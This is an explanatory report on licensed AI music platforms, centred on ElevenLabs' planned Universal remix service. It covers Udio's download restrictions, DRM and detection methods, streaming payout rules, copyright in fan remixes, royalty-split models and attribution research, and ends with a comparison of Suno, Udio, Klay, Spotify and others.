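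Udio subscribers were furious when the download button was removed. One called the removal "absolutely unbelievable" on Reddit, and another immediately asked for a refund. VCPost's *Udio Users Scramble to Save Creations as Universal Settlement Forces Policy Shift* (2025) describes paying subscribers leaving in large numbers, many of whom had spent hours on songs they could no longer download.

Andrew Sanchez, Udio's chief executive, acknowledged that users would not welcome the change. "I hate eliminating functionality for our users," he wrote in a blog post quoted by PPC Land. Udio gave subscribers on its Standard and Pro plans 1,200 extra credits for generating songs. The credits were poor compensation for people who wanted to keep their existing songs, since they couldn't download the new ones either.

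Udio soon relented and allowed downloads of the older songs for 48 hours from Monday 3 November, as FBC News' *AI song generator Udio offers brief window for downloads* (2025) reported. The window opened at 11 am Eastern time. Sanchez apologised on Reddit for the pain the company had caused, but Udio did not bring back downloads permanently.

Udio has since committed further to the closed model. By May 2026 it was building a new version that would not let users take their music off the platform, according to Music Business Worldwide. In July it adopted copy protection from BuyDRM, which helps services encrypt what they stream. Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) quotes Sanchez as saying the system would protect a growing catalogue of AI-generated music while keeping the service easy to use.

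ElevenLabs could keep fans' songs inside its platform with much less trouble than Udio had, because it has no existing users to disappoint. Udio changed the rules after people had paid and made their songs. Many of those songs were also original, with lyrics the users had written, whereas a fan who remixes a famous single may feel less entitled to download the result. But ElevenLabs would still need to state its download rules before anyone subscribed.

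### What ElevenMusic allows

ElevenMusic users can download their original songs, but ElevenLabs blocks downloads of "tracks that reference other artists' songs". It lists this restriction under a heading about protecting the original creator. When ElevenLabs released Music v2.5 on 11 September 2026, Mulliner announced that free users could download five lossless tracks a day and Pro subscribers 400 a month.

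Someone who writes lyrics and generates a country song from them can therefore keep the file, but if they turn an independent artist's folk song into a techno track, that track has to stay in the app. Mulliner doesn't define "reference", so it is less clear what happens when a user supplies only a short passage, or when the new track keeps a melody but none of the original sound.

In late November, White described users publishing and sharing tracks on ElevenMusic, or downloading them to use elsewhere. A Pro subscription costs $9.99 a month. Users can also save finished tracks directly to SoundCloud, a streaming service popular with independent musicians. White doesn't mention the block on referenced songs, but the SoundCloud button would be an obvious loophole if ElevenLabs didn't apply the same rule to it.

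Owning a track is separate from having permission to publish it. Mulliner tells users that they have rights to their tracks on every plan and keep those rights if they cancel their subscription. But commercial use depends on the plan, so a free user may have a file without being allowed to sell it.

ElevenLabs draws the same distinction in more detail for the music tools it offers outside the app. ElevenLabs' *Music Terms*, updated on 9 October 2026, cover the music generator in its main dashboard and its API, while ElevenMusic has terms of its own. Three of the plans show how downloading and publishing can come apart:

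| Plan | Monthly downloads | Release on streaming services |
|---|---:|---|
| Free | None | Prohibited |
| Starter | 30 minutes | Prohibited |
| Creator | 250 minutes | Permitted |

A Starter customer can download a song and use it in an online advertisement but can't put it on Spotify. Creator customers still can't use their songs in film, television, radio or larger commercial games. They must also check that a song doesn't infringe anyone's rights before publishing it, and follow each streaming service's rules on labelling AI music. ElevenLabs could set similar limits for Universal's music, letting fans keep a remix for private listening but not release it.

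ElevenLabs also gives these customers some protection against the kind of change that Udio made. Songs normally stay under the plan on which a customer made them, even if the customer later moves to a cheaper one. ElevenLabs must give 30 days' notice if it materially reduces customers' rights, but it can act immediately when it reasonably decides that a change is necessary to address a legal risk, which could easily include a dispute with a record label.

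ElevenMusic's rules suggest that ElevenLabs will keep fans' remixes inside the Universal platform. The company already has software that can recognise tracks made from another person's song and block their download, and it adopted this rule even for music by independent artists, who usually have less bargaining power than Universal. Under the same rule, fans could download almost nothing from the new platform, because nearly every track would be based on somebody else's song.

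The companies have said the new platform will be separate from ElevenMusic, and its rules will depend on Universal's licence and on what artists accept. Universal could ask for tighter limits than ElevenMusic has, such as no sharing outside a fan's own account, or it could allow downloads of particular songs because an artist wants remixes to circulate before a tour.

### How a service can enforce its rules

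Removing the download button stops most people from taking a track elsewhere, but a phone or browser still has to receive the audio to play it. Encryption makes that audio harder to save. The service scrambles the track, and the player requests a key from a separate server. If the user's account and device meet the rules, the server sends the key to a restricted part of the device, which unscrambles the sound for playback without giving the user an ordinary file. Advanced Television lists three systems that Udio can now use through BuyDRM: Google's Widevine, Apple's FairPlay and Microsoft's PlayReady. Udio needs several because phones and browsers don't all support the same one.

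Encryption works well against casual copying but much less well against someone determined to copy. A listener can still record the sound from a speaker with a second device, usually with some loss of quality, and a security flaw could expose the original file.

Copies that leave the platform can be found with the help of a fingerprint, a compact summary of a recording that is often based on its strongest frequencies and the time between them. A streaming service calculates a fingerprint for each upload and checks it against a database of known recordings. YouTube's Content ID has done this for rights holders for almost 20 years.

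Fingerprints work best on exact or lightly altered copies. Stretching a vocal and raising its pitch for a mashup changes the frequencies and the time between them. Good systems tolerate some of this but miss matches when the changes are heavy. A fully regenerated cover contains none of the original audio, so the service has to compare melodies instead. In the YuE2 test, the results depended heavily on which program compared the melodies.

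ElevenLabs could avoid much of this difficulty by fingerprinting every remix when a fan makes it. If it gave those fingerprints to YouTube or Spotify, they could recognise a leaked remix even if it contained no original audio. But the fan could still alter the remix after taking it off the platform, and services outside the scheme wouldn't check for it.

A watermark is a faint signal that the generator adds to the sound. A detector that knows the pattern can identify where the track came from, even if the company has kept no copy. But editing or re-recording can weaken the signal, and the detector can't trace music from a generator that doesn't add a watermark. In its general terms, ElevenLabs reserves the right to mark music as AI-generated but doesn't guarantee that any track carries a watermark, though a licence with Universal might require one.

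Some software instead attaches a record of a file's origin as metadata, using a standard called C2PA. Metadata is easier to read than a watermark but easier to lose, since converting a file to another format can remove it.

AI music detectors look for traces that generators leave by accident. Developers train the detectors on many human and AI-made recordings to pick up small regularities in the sound that listeners may not notice. They don't need cooperation from the company that made the track, but they can fail when a new model leaves different traces or someone edits the audio. They can also mistake a heavily processed human recording for AI.

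Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose a streaming service receives 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human ones a day, and its detector classifies 99% of each group correctly. It would miss 900 AI tracks and wrongly flag 900 human ones every day. A service that cuts payments for flagged tracks needs a way for musicians to appeal. YouTube usually lets creators correct the AI labels it began adding automatically to realistic videos in May 2026, but they can't remove a label if the file's C2PA metadata shows that AI made the whole video.

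Fan remixes are hard for all these detectors to classify, because a remix may combine a real vocal with generated drums. If a detector gives only a yes-or-no answer for the whole track, either answer could be reasonable. None of these tools can determine from the sound alone whether the fan had permission, so a service would also need a record of which remixes the rights holders had licensed.

### How streaming services treat AI tracks

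Even if ElevenLabs allowed open export, fans would still have to meet the rules of the services where they wanted to publish, and those rules became noticeably stricter in late 2026.

On 4 December, YouTube announced that it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from its music subscription payouts. In the company's statement, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026), Waleed Diab, who heads YouTube's business with record companies, wrote that subscription money "should benefit the people who make the music" and described the change as still rolling out. Universal's Michael Nash, quoted in the same post, called the change "a very meaningful step".

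YouTube has not banned these tracks. Flynn (2026) reports in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that they can still earn advertising revenue, and that musicians who use AI to help with a song remain eligible for subscription payouts. YouTube has also been recommending low-quality AI music less often and labelling songs in which AI played a significant part.

*YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Diab explained the change to the Financial Times by saying low-effort tracks were taking market share and money from human artists. But he said the financial effect on artists had not been significant so far, and he declined to say how much AI music YouTube carries. The change therefore looks more like a precaution taken after months of lobbying by music executives than a response to large losses.

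YouTube identifies fully AI tracks with its own detection technology, uploaders' disclosures and watermarks. In its statement, YouTube doesn't explain how it will treat licensed fan remixes. A remix that keeps the singer's original vocal shouldn't count as fully AI, but a new interpretation with a generated singer and band might, even though people wrote the song and agreed to its use. If YouTube judged tracks only by their sound, it could exclude a licensed cover from subscription payouts along with songs that no human had worked on.

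Other services have taken different approaches, according to Flynn. Tidal said in November that it would ban fully AI-generated music from 9 December. It had previously only excluded such music from royalties. Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. Spotify labels AI-generated artists and restricts how often it recommends them. It also relies on its existing rule that a track earns royalties only after reaching 1,000 streams. That rule could affect fan remixes made with or without AI, because most would probably have small audiences.

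The same fully AI-generated cover could therefore earn advertising money on YouTube, never appear in Deezer's recommendations and be banned from Tidal. That makes open export less valuable than it seems, particularly for new interpretations. It gives Universal another reason to keep those interpretations on its partner's platform, where the companies can set their own rules for licensed remixes.

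In its statement, YouTube also introduced a tool that searches for AI-generated imitations of a participating artist's singing voice. When the tool finds a match, the artist can request its removal or leave it up. If the Universal platform let fans export personalised vocals, the tool might flag a licensed birthday song in the artist's voice as readily as a fake like "I'm Back". The artist's team would then have to work out which clips the artist had approved. Unlike Content ID, the tool does not let artists earn money from what it finds, though Diab told Flynn that this could come later.

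### Who owns a fan's remix

Under US law, fans can own only what they personally created. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone, even when revised many times, generally don't give a person enough control over an AI system's output to be its author. But people can hold copyright in their own work that remains recognisable in the output, in their creative arrangement of AI-generated material, and in creative changes they make afterwards. The office decides this case by case, and applicants for registration must exclude AI-generated parts that are more than trivial.

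Suppose a licensed platform offered Aretha Franklin's recording of "Rolling in the Deep", and a fan asked for drum-and-bass backing under her vocal. The existing owners would keep their rights in her performance and the song. The generated backing would probably have no copyright owner, because the fan wrote only a request and a model can't be an author.

A fan who wrote and sang an extra verse could own the new words and the recording of that performance. A fan who used an editor to choose between several generated takes and arrange them in an unusual order might also own a narrow copyright in the arrangement. If software automatically matched verse with verse, the fan would have much less to claim.

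US copyright law gives no protection to any part of a new work that uses existing material unlawfully. A new verse that a fan writes for a remix could therefore qualify for copyright if the remix is licensed, but might not if it is unlicensed.

A platform's terms can divide rights between the company and its users, but they can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. When ElevenLabs tells customers that they keep any rights in their output, it is promising not to claim those rights. The customer may still have no copyright to enforce against someone who copies an AI-generated drum part.

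If a fan's remix became popular on the Universal platform, the artist could generally reuse its AI-generated backing in an official release without a copyright licence from the fan, which could cause resentment. The artist would need a licence to use the fan's own lyrics or singing, unless the platform's terms required fans to hand over those rights when they joined. Universal and ElevenLabs have not said what rights they will ask for.

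## How money could reach artists and songwriters

Mati Staniszewski said artists and songwriters would be "fairly compensated", but neither company has published a formula. Fans would presumably pay ElevenLabs, which would pay Universal and any other labels and publishers with rights in the song. Those companies would then pay their artists and songwriters. An artist's payment would therefore depend on both the new licence and the artist's own contract, which may be decades old. Both are private, but ElevenLabs' earlier music licences and the remix tools at Spotify and Deezer show some of the ways artists and songwriters could be paid.

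### Ways ElevenLabs could pay

ElevenLabs could pay Universal an advance before any fan makes a remix, then deduct it from the royalties it later owes. Suppose ElevenLabs paid $10 million and fans' use of the platform earned only $4 million in royalties. Universal would keep the other $6 million, which no particular song had earned, and would have to decide whether and how to share it with artists. The music industry calls this leftover money breakage.

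A training fee would pay for using recordings or compositions to train a model. It would also go first to labels and publishers, since they license the copyrights. A flat fee is simple because nobody has to work out what each song contributed, but it doesn't grow if the model becomes popular.

Under a subscription share, ElevenLabs would put part of what fans pay into a royalty pool and divide it among rights holders. Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, told staff in a note that artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Labels and publishers would normally receive subscription money first too, though in some countries a collecting society handles part of the songwriters' share.

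ElevenLabs could also pay a small amount each time a fan generates a track from a song, or each time somebody plays the result. The two methods can give very different totals. If a fan generates 20 versions of a chorus, keeps one and plays it 100 times, that is 20 uses under the first method and 100 under the second.

Reports in several outlets that the major labels want payment per play all come from one Financial Times story, *Music labels close to landmark AI licensing deals*, published on 2 October 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Record labels could strike ‘landmark’ AI music licensing deals ‘within weeks’* lists ElevenLabs among the companies in those talks. Reuters could not immediately confirm the story, according to its own report, *Universal Music, Warner Music nearing AI licensing deals, Financial Times reports*. *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup* later relied on the Financial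 Times story to suggest that Klay, another licensed AI music company, would probably pay per stream. The story is good evidence of what Universal was asking for eleven months before it signed with ElevenLabs, but weak evidence of the terms it agreed to.

Universal could also take equity in ElevenLabs. According to Music Business Worldwide, Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the major labels were seeking licence fees and a small amount of equity from Suno and Udio. Since no particular song earns the shares, ordinary royalty accounting has no rule for dividing any profit from them. When Taylor Swift signed with Universal in 2018, she announced that the company had agreed to share the proceeds of any sale of its Spotify shares with its artists, without deducting what they owed the label. That promise was about Spotify shares, so artists would need a new one for shares in ElevenLabs.

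Payment for the use of an artist's voice is the most likely to go directly to the artist, because the performer initially holds the right to license it. But some recording contracts may entitle the label to a share.

### What Kobalt and Merlin negotiated

Kobalt's 2025 licence for ElevenLabs' song generator is the best-documented precedent. Billboard obtained an email to the publisher's clients that described a worldwide, two-year deal. Songwriters who opted in would receive a "pro-rata share of a royalty pool", based on their share of the works ElevenLabs used for training. A source told Billboard that the formula also gave more weight to works popular on other digital platforms, but would not say how popularity was measured.

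Suppose the pool held $100,000 and ElevenLabs had trained on 10,000 compositions. A songwriter with 20 of them would receive $200 if every work counted equally. If her songs were popular enough to count three times as much as the average, she would receive $600. Neither payment would depend on how many songs like hers users generated.

This formula avoids the need for attribution, and it suits a product that Kobalt described to its clients as a production music library for studios, brands and creators. It would suit a fan platform less well, because fans will pick songs by name, and under Kobalt's formula a song they remixed constantly would earn no more than an equally popular song that nobody remixed.

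Less is known about Merlin's licence, though Billboard's source said it had a similar payment structure. ElevenLabs (2025) gave no payment terms when it announced the two deals.

Kobalt also secured an unusually large share for songwriters. Music Business Worldwide reported that recordings and compositions would each receive about half of the royalties, whereas in streaming, recordings receive about 75% and compositions 25%. American publishers often blame the streaming split on the compulsory licence, which prevents them from refusing permission and negotiating freely. They can refuse to license songs for AI training, which gave Kobalt more bargaining power.

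Kobalt's contract also includes a most-favoured-nation clause. If ElevenLabs gives the owner of a recording better terms than Kobalt has, Kobalt's terms automatically improve to match. Music Business Worldwide noted that this could put off large labels that want to earn more than publishers do. If the clause applies to the fan platform, ElevenLabs could not offer Universal's labels a higher rate without also raising Kobalt's, but it may not apply, because Kobalt licensed its music for a different product. The clause would also expire in August 2027, perhaps only months after the new platform opens, if the two years began when ElevenLabs announced the deal in August 2025.

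### How Spotify and Deezer pay for remixes

According to iMusician, each fan remix in Deezer's Remix Lab stays linked to the original recording, and Deezer attributes its streams to the original rights holders. Deezer can do this easily because fans change existing recordings with tools such as tempo and reverb controls, so it always knows which recording they used. The fan who made the remix apparently gets no share of the revenue.

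Spotify plans something similar for its AI tool. The Financial Times' sources said that royalties from fans' remixes would go to the artists behind the original songs, and that plays would count towards the originals on Spotify's charts, according to Music Business Worldwide. But the tool will also let fans make a song sound like a cover by a different artist. Two artists would have a claim, one for the song and one for the voice, and the sources mentioned payment only for the song.

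In May 2026, Spotify described the tool as a source of income on top of what artists already earn from the service. In September, its co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said instead that a fan's remix "increases the share of the streaming pool that you get". Whether other artists lose money depends on which description is accurate.

Suppose an ordinary streaming pool holds $1 million and pays for 100 million plays, or one cent each. A song with one million plays earns $10,000. Remixes bring the song another million plays, which replace plays of other songs. If Spotify counts the remix plays in the ordinary pool, the song earns $20,000 and all the other songs together lose $10,000. If Spotify instead pays for the remixes with $10,000 from subscriptions to the new tool, the song still gains about $10,000, but the other songs together lose only about $100, because the $1 million is divided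 among the remaining 99 million plays and each is worth slightly more.

In October, Hypebot noted that Spotify and Believe had announced their agreement without giving royalty rates or saying how revenue would be divided. Dividing revenue is easier for ElevenLabs because its platform won't share a royalty pool with an ordinary streaming service. The platform's revenue will be new money for the music industry unless fans cut back on other music subscriptions to pay for it.

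### An example with invented figures

Suppose 400,000 fans each pay ElevenLabs $5 a month, for a total of $2 million. ElevenLabs keeps $800,000 and splits the other $1.2 million equally, with $600,000 going to recordings and $600,000 to compositions. These figures and the contract terms below are invented, because the companies have published none.

If ElevenLabs divides the recording pool by how often fans use each song in generations, a song used in 3% of them earns $18,000. If it divides the pool by ordinary streams instead, and the same song has 1% of them, it earns $6,000. An artist whose contract pays a 25% royalty would get $4,500 in the first case and $1,500 in the second. An old hit that fans love to rework but seldom stream would therefore earn more if the pool were divided by generations, while a current hit that few people want to change would earn less.

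The artist may not receive any of this in cash at first. Labels usually pay an artist an advance before an album and keep the artist's royalties until they have recovered the advance. If the artist still owed $50,000 and had no other income from the label, royalties of $4,500 a month would lead to a first payment in the twelfth month, and royalties of $1,500 a month would lead to one in the thirty-fourth.

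The 25% rate is also open to dispute, because some contracts pay a higher rate when a label licenses a recording than when it sells copies. In *F.B.T. Productions v. Aftermath Records* (2010), a federal appeals court agreed with Eminem's early producers that digital downloads were licences. Aftermath, a Universal label, therefore owed them 50% instead of the 12% to 20% it paid on sales. If the artist in this example had a similar clause and it applied to fan remixes, the $4,500 would become $9,000.

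The split between recordings and compositions matters just as much. The table compares an equal split with the usual streaming split for a song used in 3% of generations, assuming songwriters receive 75% of what their composition earns.

| Monthly amount | Equal split | 75% to recordings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recording earns | $18,000 | $27,000 |
| Composition earns | $18,000 | $9,000 |
| Artist receives | $4,500 | $6,750 |
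| Songwriters receive | $13,500 | $6,750 |
| Label and publisher keep | $18,000 | $22,500 |

Songwriters would earn twice as much under the equal split as under the streaming split, while a performer who didn't write the song would earn a third less. A singer who wrote the whole song would earn $18,000 instead of $13,500. On these contract terms, Universal would keep $4,500 less under the equal split even if it controlled both the recording and the composition. It therefore has a financial reason to prefer the streaming split, even though it owns a large publisher.

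Paying by generation would also encourage cheating. If fans made a million tracks a month, the song used in each track would earn about 60 cents from the recording pool. An independent artist who owned the recording could pay $5 for a subscription, generate 1,000 versions of their own single and collect about $600. ElevenLabs could limit how many generations it counts, or count only tracks that other people play. It could also divide each fan's payment only among the songs that fan used, which would limit the recording money from one subscription to $1.50.

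### Working out which songs contributed

All these calculations require ElevenLabs to know which songs fans used. For a remix or a mashup, it can log the songs the fan picks.

When someone types "slow country ballad with a female singer" into a song generator, they don't pick a song that the service can log. Thousands of recordings may have shaped what the model learned about country ballads. The service would have to estimate their contributions from the finished track or from the model itself, and current methods are unreliable.

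#### Similarity methods

Similarity methods find the tracks in a catalogue that most closely match a generated track. They work with any generator, but two songs may share a common chord progression even if neither influenced the other.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such methods find copied music. Most of the researchers work for Neutune, a Korean company that makes attribution software. They generated 994 instrumental stems with their own model and used four programs to search its training data for matches. Three listeners checked the 171 stems that at least one program had flagged, and confirmed 32 copies.

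Neutune's own program, musicDNA, found 29 of the 32 copies, or 91%. But it flagged 59 stems in all, so only 49% of its matches were correct. If a service paid royalties automatically on those matches, about half the payments would be wrong. CLEWS, which YuE2's developers used to check whether covers were recognisable, found 22 copies and raised 38 false alarms. CLAP, a general audio model that responds mainly to the kind of sound, found only one copy.

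The test probably overstates how well these programs would do in practice. The three listeners were among the paper's authors, and nobody checked the stems that none of the four programs had flagged. In 31 of the 32 confirmed cases, the match was a duplicate entry of a recording the model had received as input. None involved a melody copied in a different sound, which is how most covers would reuse a song.

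#### Influence methods

Influence methods estimate how a model's output would have changed if a particular song had been missing from the training data. The surest way is to retrain the model without the song, but doing this for each song in a catalogue of millions would be far too expensive. Researchers therefore calculate approximations from the trained model.

In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two of these approximations, EKFAC and D-TRAK. They trained an open music model on the catalogues of 22 artists, then trained 22 more versions, each with one artist left out. They measured each artist's contribution directly by comparing how well the versions accounted for 200 generated tracks, and checked the estimates against these measurements.

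EKFAC and D-TRAK ranked contributions about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly a thousand. A service that multiplied the scores by its revenue could therefore pay very different amounts depending on the method. For six artists under EKFAC and three under D-TRAK, the estimates tended to fall when the true contribution rose.

The researchers also worked out how much of an artist's pay should depend on these scores. In their model, an artist receives a fixed fee plus a royalty:

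payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × attribution score × revenue

The recommended royalty rate is *I*/*α*, kept between 0 and 1. *I* measures how closely the scores follow the true contribution, and *α* measures how much the artist dislikes unpredictable income. If the errors are random, *I* is 0 for useless scores and 1 for perfect ones. For an artist with an *α* of 2, an *I* of 0.5 would give a royalty rate of 25%. The median artist's scores had an *I* of only about 0.05, which at the same *α* would give a rate of about 2.5%, so nearly all the pay would come from the fixed fee.

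With either method, at most one of the 22 artists had scores accurate enough for royalties to work better than a fixed fee. In a second test, which used melodies and harmonies by 100 artists, no artist had scores that accurate.

The recommended rates depend on the researchers' goal that pay should follow contribution. They show that a platform seeking only profit would offer a fixed fee even if attribution were perfect, because it would have to pay artists extra to accept an uncertain income. But their finding that the scores are inaccurate doesn't depend on that goal and is a strong argument against using today's influence methods to set royalties.

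#### Logging the songs fans choose

A log is much more reliable, but it records only that the software received a song, not whether the song affected the result. Anyone can hear the song's effect in a remix that keeps the original vocal, but the effect is harder to judge in a fully regenerated interpretation.

Kim and colleagues tested this by changing the inputs to their model, MixAudio, which takes a short recording as a guide to an instrument's sound and can also follow the harmony of a backing track. When they used a different short recording, the generated stem's similarity to it rose from 0.63 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 they measured between a stem and its own input. When they changed the backing track, the stem followed the new harmony. ACE-Step 1.5 also copied the sound of the short recording but largely ignored the backing track's harmony. A service that used ACE-Step and paid for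 every logged input would therefore pay for some songs that had little effect. The researchers did not generate vocals, which fans would probably notice most.

A log also leaves out the music a model learned from. Kim and colleagues found one stem that copied a training recording whose owner did not appear in the log. The copying recurred in all eight repeats with the same inputs, but in none of the eight repeats without the backing track. Such copying was rare in their test, though the programs may have missed other cases.

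Even when the model copies nothing outright, the drums in a fan's remix depend on the work of drummers in the training data. Those drummers would earn nothing if royalties were based only on a log of the songs that fans pick. ElevenLabs could pay usage royalties for those songs and a separate training fee for the recordings used to train the model. It could divide the training fee with a formula like Kobalt's, which doesn't depend on unreliable influence scores.

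### Disputes over secrecy and shares

Many artists expect the major labels to negotiate secret deals that put the labels' own profits first, according to Complete Music Update's *As FT says major labels are close to landmark AI licensing deals*. The article argues that this largely happened with the first streaming licences. Universal has a commercial reason to keep its terms private. Music Business Worldwide reported that Sir Lucian Grainge told staff in October 2025 that the company was engaged with nearly a dozen partners on AI. If the terms were public, each partner would probably ask for the lowest rate another had obtained. But artists can't check their payments without knowing the rate and how often fans used their songs. Universal could let an independent auditor check both, or publish the formula for dividing the pool while keeping the total fee private.

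Secrecy also makes it easier to offer stars better terms than other artists. That may be unfair, but a single rate could keep stars from joining. Zhang and colleagues argue that under a uniform contract, the first artists to leave are those who can earn the most elsewhere, and they are often the hardest to replace.

After Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, the Music Artists Coalition asked what percentage of the revenue artists would receive, according to Music Business Worldwide. It also asked whether artists would get the settlement money or labels would put it towards artists' unrecovered advances. Complete Music Update (2025) reported that the coalition wants "splits that reflect the fundamental value of their creative work".

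Universal Music Group says publicly that its artists will share in AI income. Its joint announcement with Udio said the new licences would provide "further revenue opportunities" for its artists and songwriters, in addition to the settlement. Bloomberg reported that Universal's artists would be compensated from both the settlement and the licences. Neither source specifies the artists' share or what happens to those with unrecovered advances. Universal's artist costs were 46.7% of its revenue in 2025, but that average covers many kinds of contract and doesn't show what a particular artist would earn from a remix.

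The dispute spread across the industry in June 2026, when 31 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers signed an open letter to labels and publishers, according to Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026). They demanded consent, fair pay and full transparency in the letter, which appears in the European Music Managers Alliance's *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*. AXS TV reports that they also wanted artists to get clear information about a deal before having to decide on it. Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse* quotes Annabella Coldrick, who heads the Music Managers Forum in Britain, as saying that artists had supported the industry's demand that AI companies ask permission and now wanted "the same courtesy" from labels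 and publishers.

Session musicians may have the most to lose, because many receive a fee but no royalty from the label. The American Federation of Musicians supported the labels' lawsuits against Suno and Udio but has since begun legal action against Universal and Warner for settling such cases without compensating musicians, according to The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements*. On the ElevenLabs platform, a fan could build a mashup around a session drummer's performance, and the drummer might earn nothing from it.

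Songwriters are also contesting the streaming split. Complete Music Update notes that recordings and compositions usually earn equal amounts when someone licenses a song for a video. According to Billboard, David Israelite, head of the American music publishers' association, told independent publishers in April 2025 that the song was at least as valuable as the recording in an AI model.

The best way to split the money may depend on what the fan makes. A remix built around a famous vocal performance relies heavily on the recording, while a new interpretation that replaces every recorded sound mainly uses the composition. ElevenLabs could pay a larger share for the recording on remixes and a larger share to songwriters on new interpretations. That would be fairer than one split for everything, but harder to explain to artists, and it would need a rule for tracks that mix the two.

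Publishers have not been much more open than labels about how they will share AI income. Israelite's association announced its own agreements with AI companies in June 2026 and promised its members details on how to opt in. But The Next Web's *From AI deals to streaming fraud* reports that the association did not disclose how songwriters would be paid.

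## Other licensed AI music services and Universal's other deals

ElevenLabs spent more than a year licensing independent music before it signed with Universal. Suno and Udio signed with labels only after releasing their song generators and being sued. Universal has since licensed several companies that compete with ElevenLabs, and it is still suing Suno.

### How ElevenLabs came to Universal

ElevenLabs' first known music licence came from SourceAudio, which runs a platform where film and advertising producers find songs. On 22 July 2025, SourceAudio (2025) announced that it would give ElevenLabs access to millions of songs from a network of more than 4,000 catalogues. The songs' owners had already cleared them for AI training. A model can learn from such songs how a bass line fits a drum pattern, but few fans would ask for any of them by name.

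ElevenLabs launched its song generator two weeks later, on 5 August, and announced its agreements with Merlin and Kobalt the same day. Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals* reports that artists and songwriters from those two companies would help develop a later model, Eleven Music Pro. The August model was therefore probably not trained on their songs. Two weeks is also very little time to train and test a music model, so it may not have used many of SourceAudio's songs either, unless ElevenLabs had access to them well before the SourceAudio deal was announced. ElevenLabs sought licences earlier than its rivals did, but the dates don't show that it licensed everything before training began.

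The generator's original terms barred users from typing the name of an artist, songwriter, song, album, publisher or label, or a recognisable part of a song's lyrics. The Universal platform will instead have to let fans choose the hits they want to remix.

Believe confirmed its own licence on 30 April 2026, the week ElevenLabs opened the full version of ElevenMusic. By the time ElevenLabs announced the Universal agreement that September, it could show a major label a working app that allowed remixing but blocked downloads of the remixes. It had also missed at least one possible partner, the music company BMG. In December 2024 ElevenLabs announced a partnership with BMG's owner, the German media group Bertelsmann, that included plans for AI-generated music, but BMG later signed with Suno.

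In their announcement, Universal and ElevenLabs called the collaboration "first-of-its-kind". It was ElevenLabs' first agreement with a major label, but Klay, a smaller AI music company, had signed agreements with Universal, Sony and Warner in 2025.

### Why Suno and Udio licensed later

Suno released a test version of its generator in July 2023, more than two years before its first agreement with a major label. UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) quotes an early investor as saying that he probably wouldn't have put money into Suno if it had started out with label deals. "I think that they needed to make this product without the constraints," he told Rolling Stone.

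The approach won Suno a large audience. In its answer to that complaint, Suno (2026) confirmed that more than 12 million people had used its software to make music. But the approach also left Suno with lawsuits over music it had already copied, and a later licence from one label doesn't settle the other labels' claims.

Warner settled with Udio in November 2025 and with Suno about a week later, and both settlements led to partnerships. Universal has settled only with Udio, and Sony has settled with neither. Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al* records that in April 2026 a judge in New York refused to dismiss a claim against Udio under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing copy protection. Sony has since filed a second suit there over thousands of recordings, after the court refused to let it expand the original case, according to Law360's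 *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

#### Suno's v6 models

Suno released its v6 models on 9 September 2026 and retired its older ones the same day. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) quotes Suno's Jack Brody as saying the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data than its earlier models.

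Suno says it developed v6 with partners including Warner, BMG and Believe. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno trained v6 on licensed Warner music and user data, and that at launch it was only just adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists. Brody said the agreements included revenue sharing but wouldn't give the terms.

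Suno says the user data consists of people's preferences, not the audio they upload. Suno makes two versions of a song for each request and records signs of which one the user prefers. If enough people choose the version with the louder vocal, for example, Suno can adjust its model to produce louder vocals.

*Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the two companies dispute that v6 is free of their music. They argued in a new lawsuit that Suno had found an indirect way to train it on unlicensed recordings. Preference data is one possible route, because users of the older models were choosing between songs whose quality came partly from unlicensed training. A single choice carries very little information, but many millions of them could pass on some of what the older models had learned. Training v6 on songs that the older models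 produced would be a much more direct connection, but Suno hasn't said that it did this.

### How the services compare

The table lists the main known licences and each service's latest reported status. ElevenLabs and Udio each have two status entries because their existing products are separate from the ones they are building with Universal.

| Company | Rights holders signed | Licence to train | What users can make | Status by December 2026 |
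|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | SourceAudio, Merlin, Kobalt, Believe, Universal | Yes for SourceAudio, and for Merlin and Kobalt music whose owners opt in; undisclosed for Universal | Original songs and remixes of independent music; remixes and mashups of Universal songs planned | ElevenMusic open; Universal platform in development |
| Udio | Universal, Warner, Believe | Yes for Universal | Original songs; remixes, mashups and songs in an artist's style or voice planned | Existing service open without downloads; new service last reported in development in September |
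| Klay | Universal, Sony, Warner | Yes | New versions of existing songs | Public launch unconfirmed |
| Suno | Warner, BMG, Believe | Yes, but not for Universal or Sony | Original songs, and covers of audio that users have the rights to | Open, with v6 since 9 September |
| Stability AI | Universal; all three major labels have invested | Undisclosed for Universal | Tools for professional musicians | Release of the joint tools unconfirmed |
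| Spotify | Universal, Merlin, Kobalt, Believe | Undisclosed | Covers and remixes of existing songs | Launch expected in early 2027 |

Suno has the most users of the companies that specialise in generating songs, but it is the only company in the table without a Universal licence. Its product also differs most from the planned platform, because its users mainly ask for new songs and don't need to start from a famous recording.

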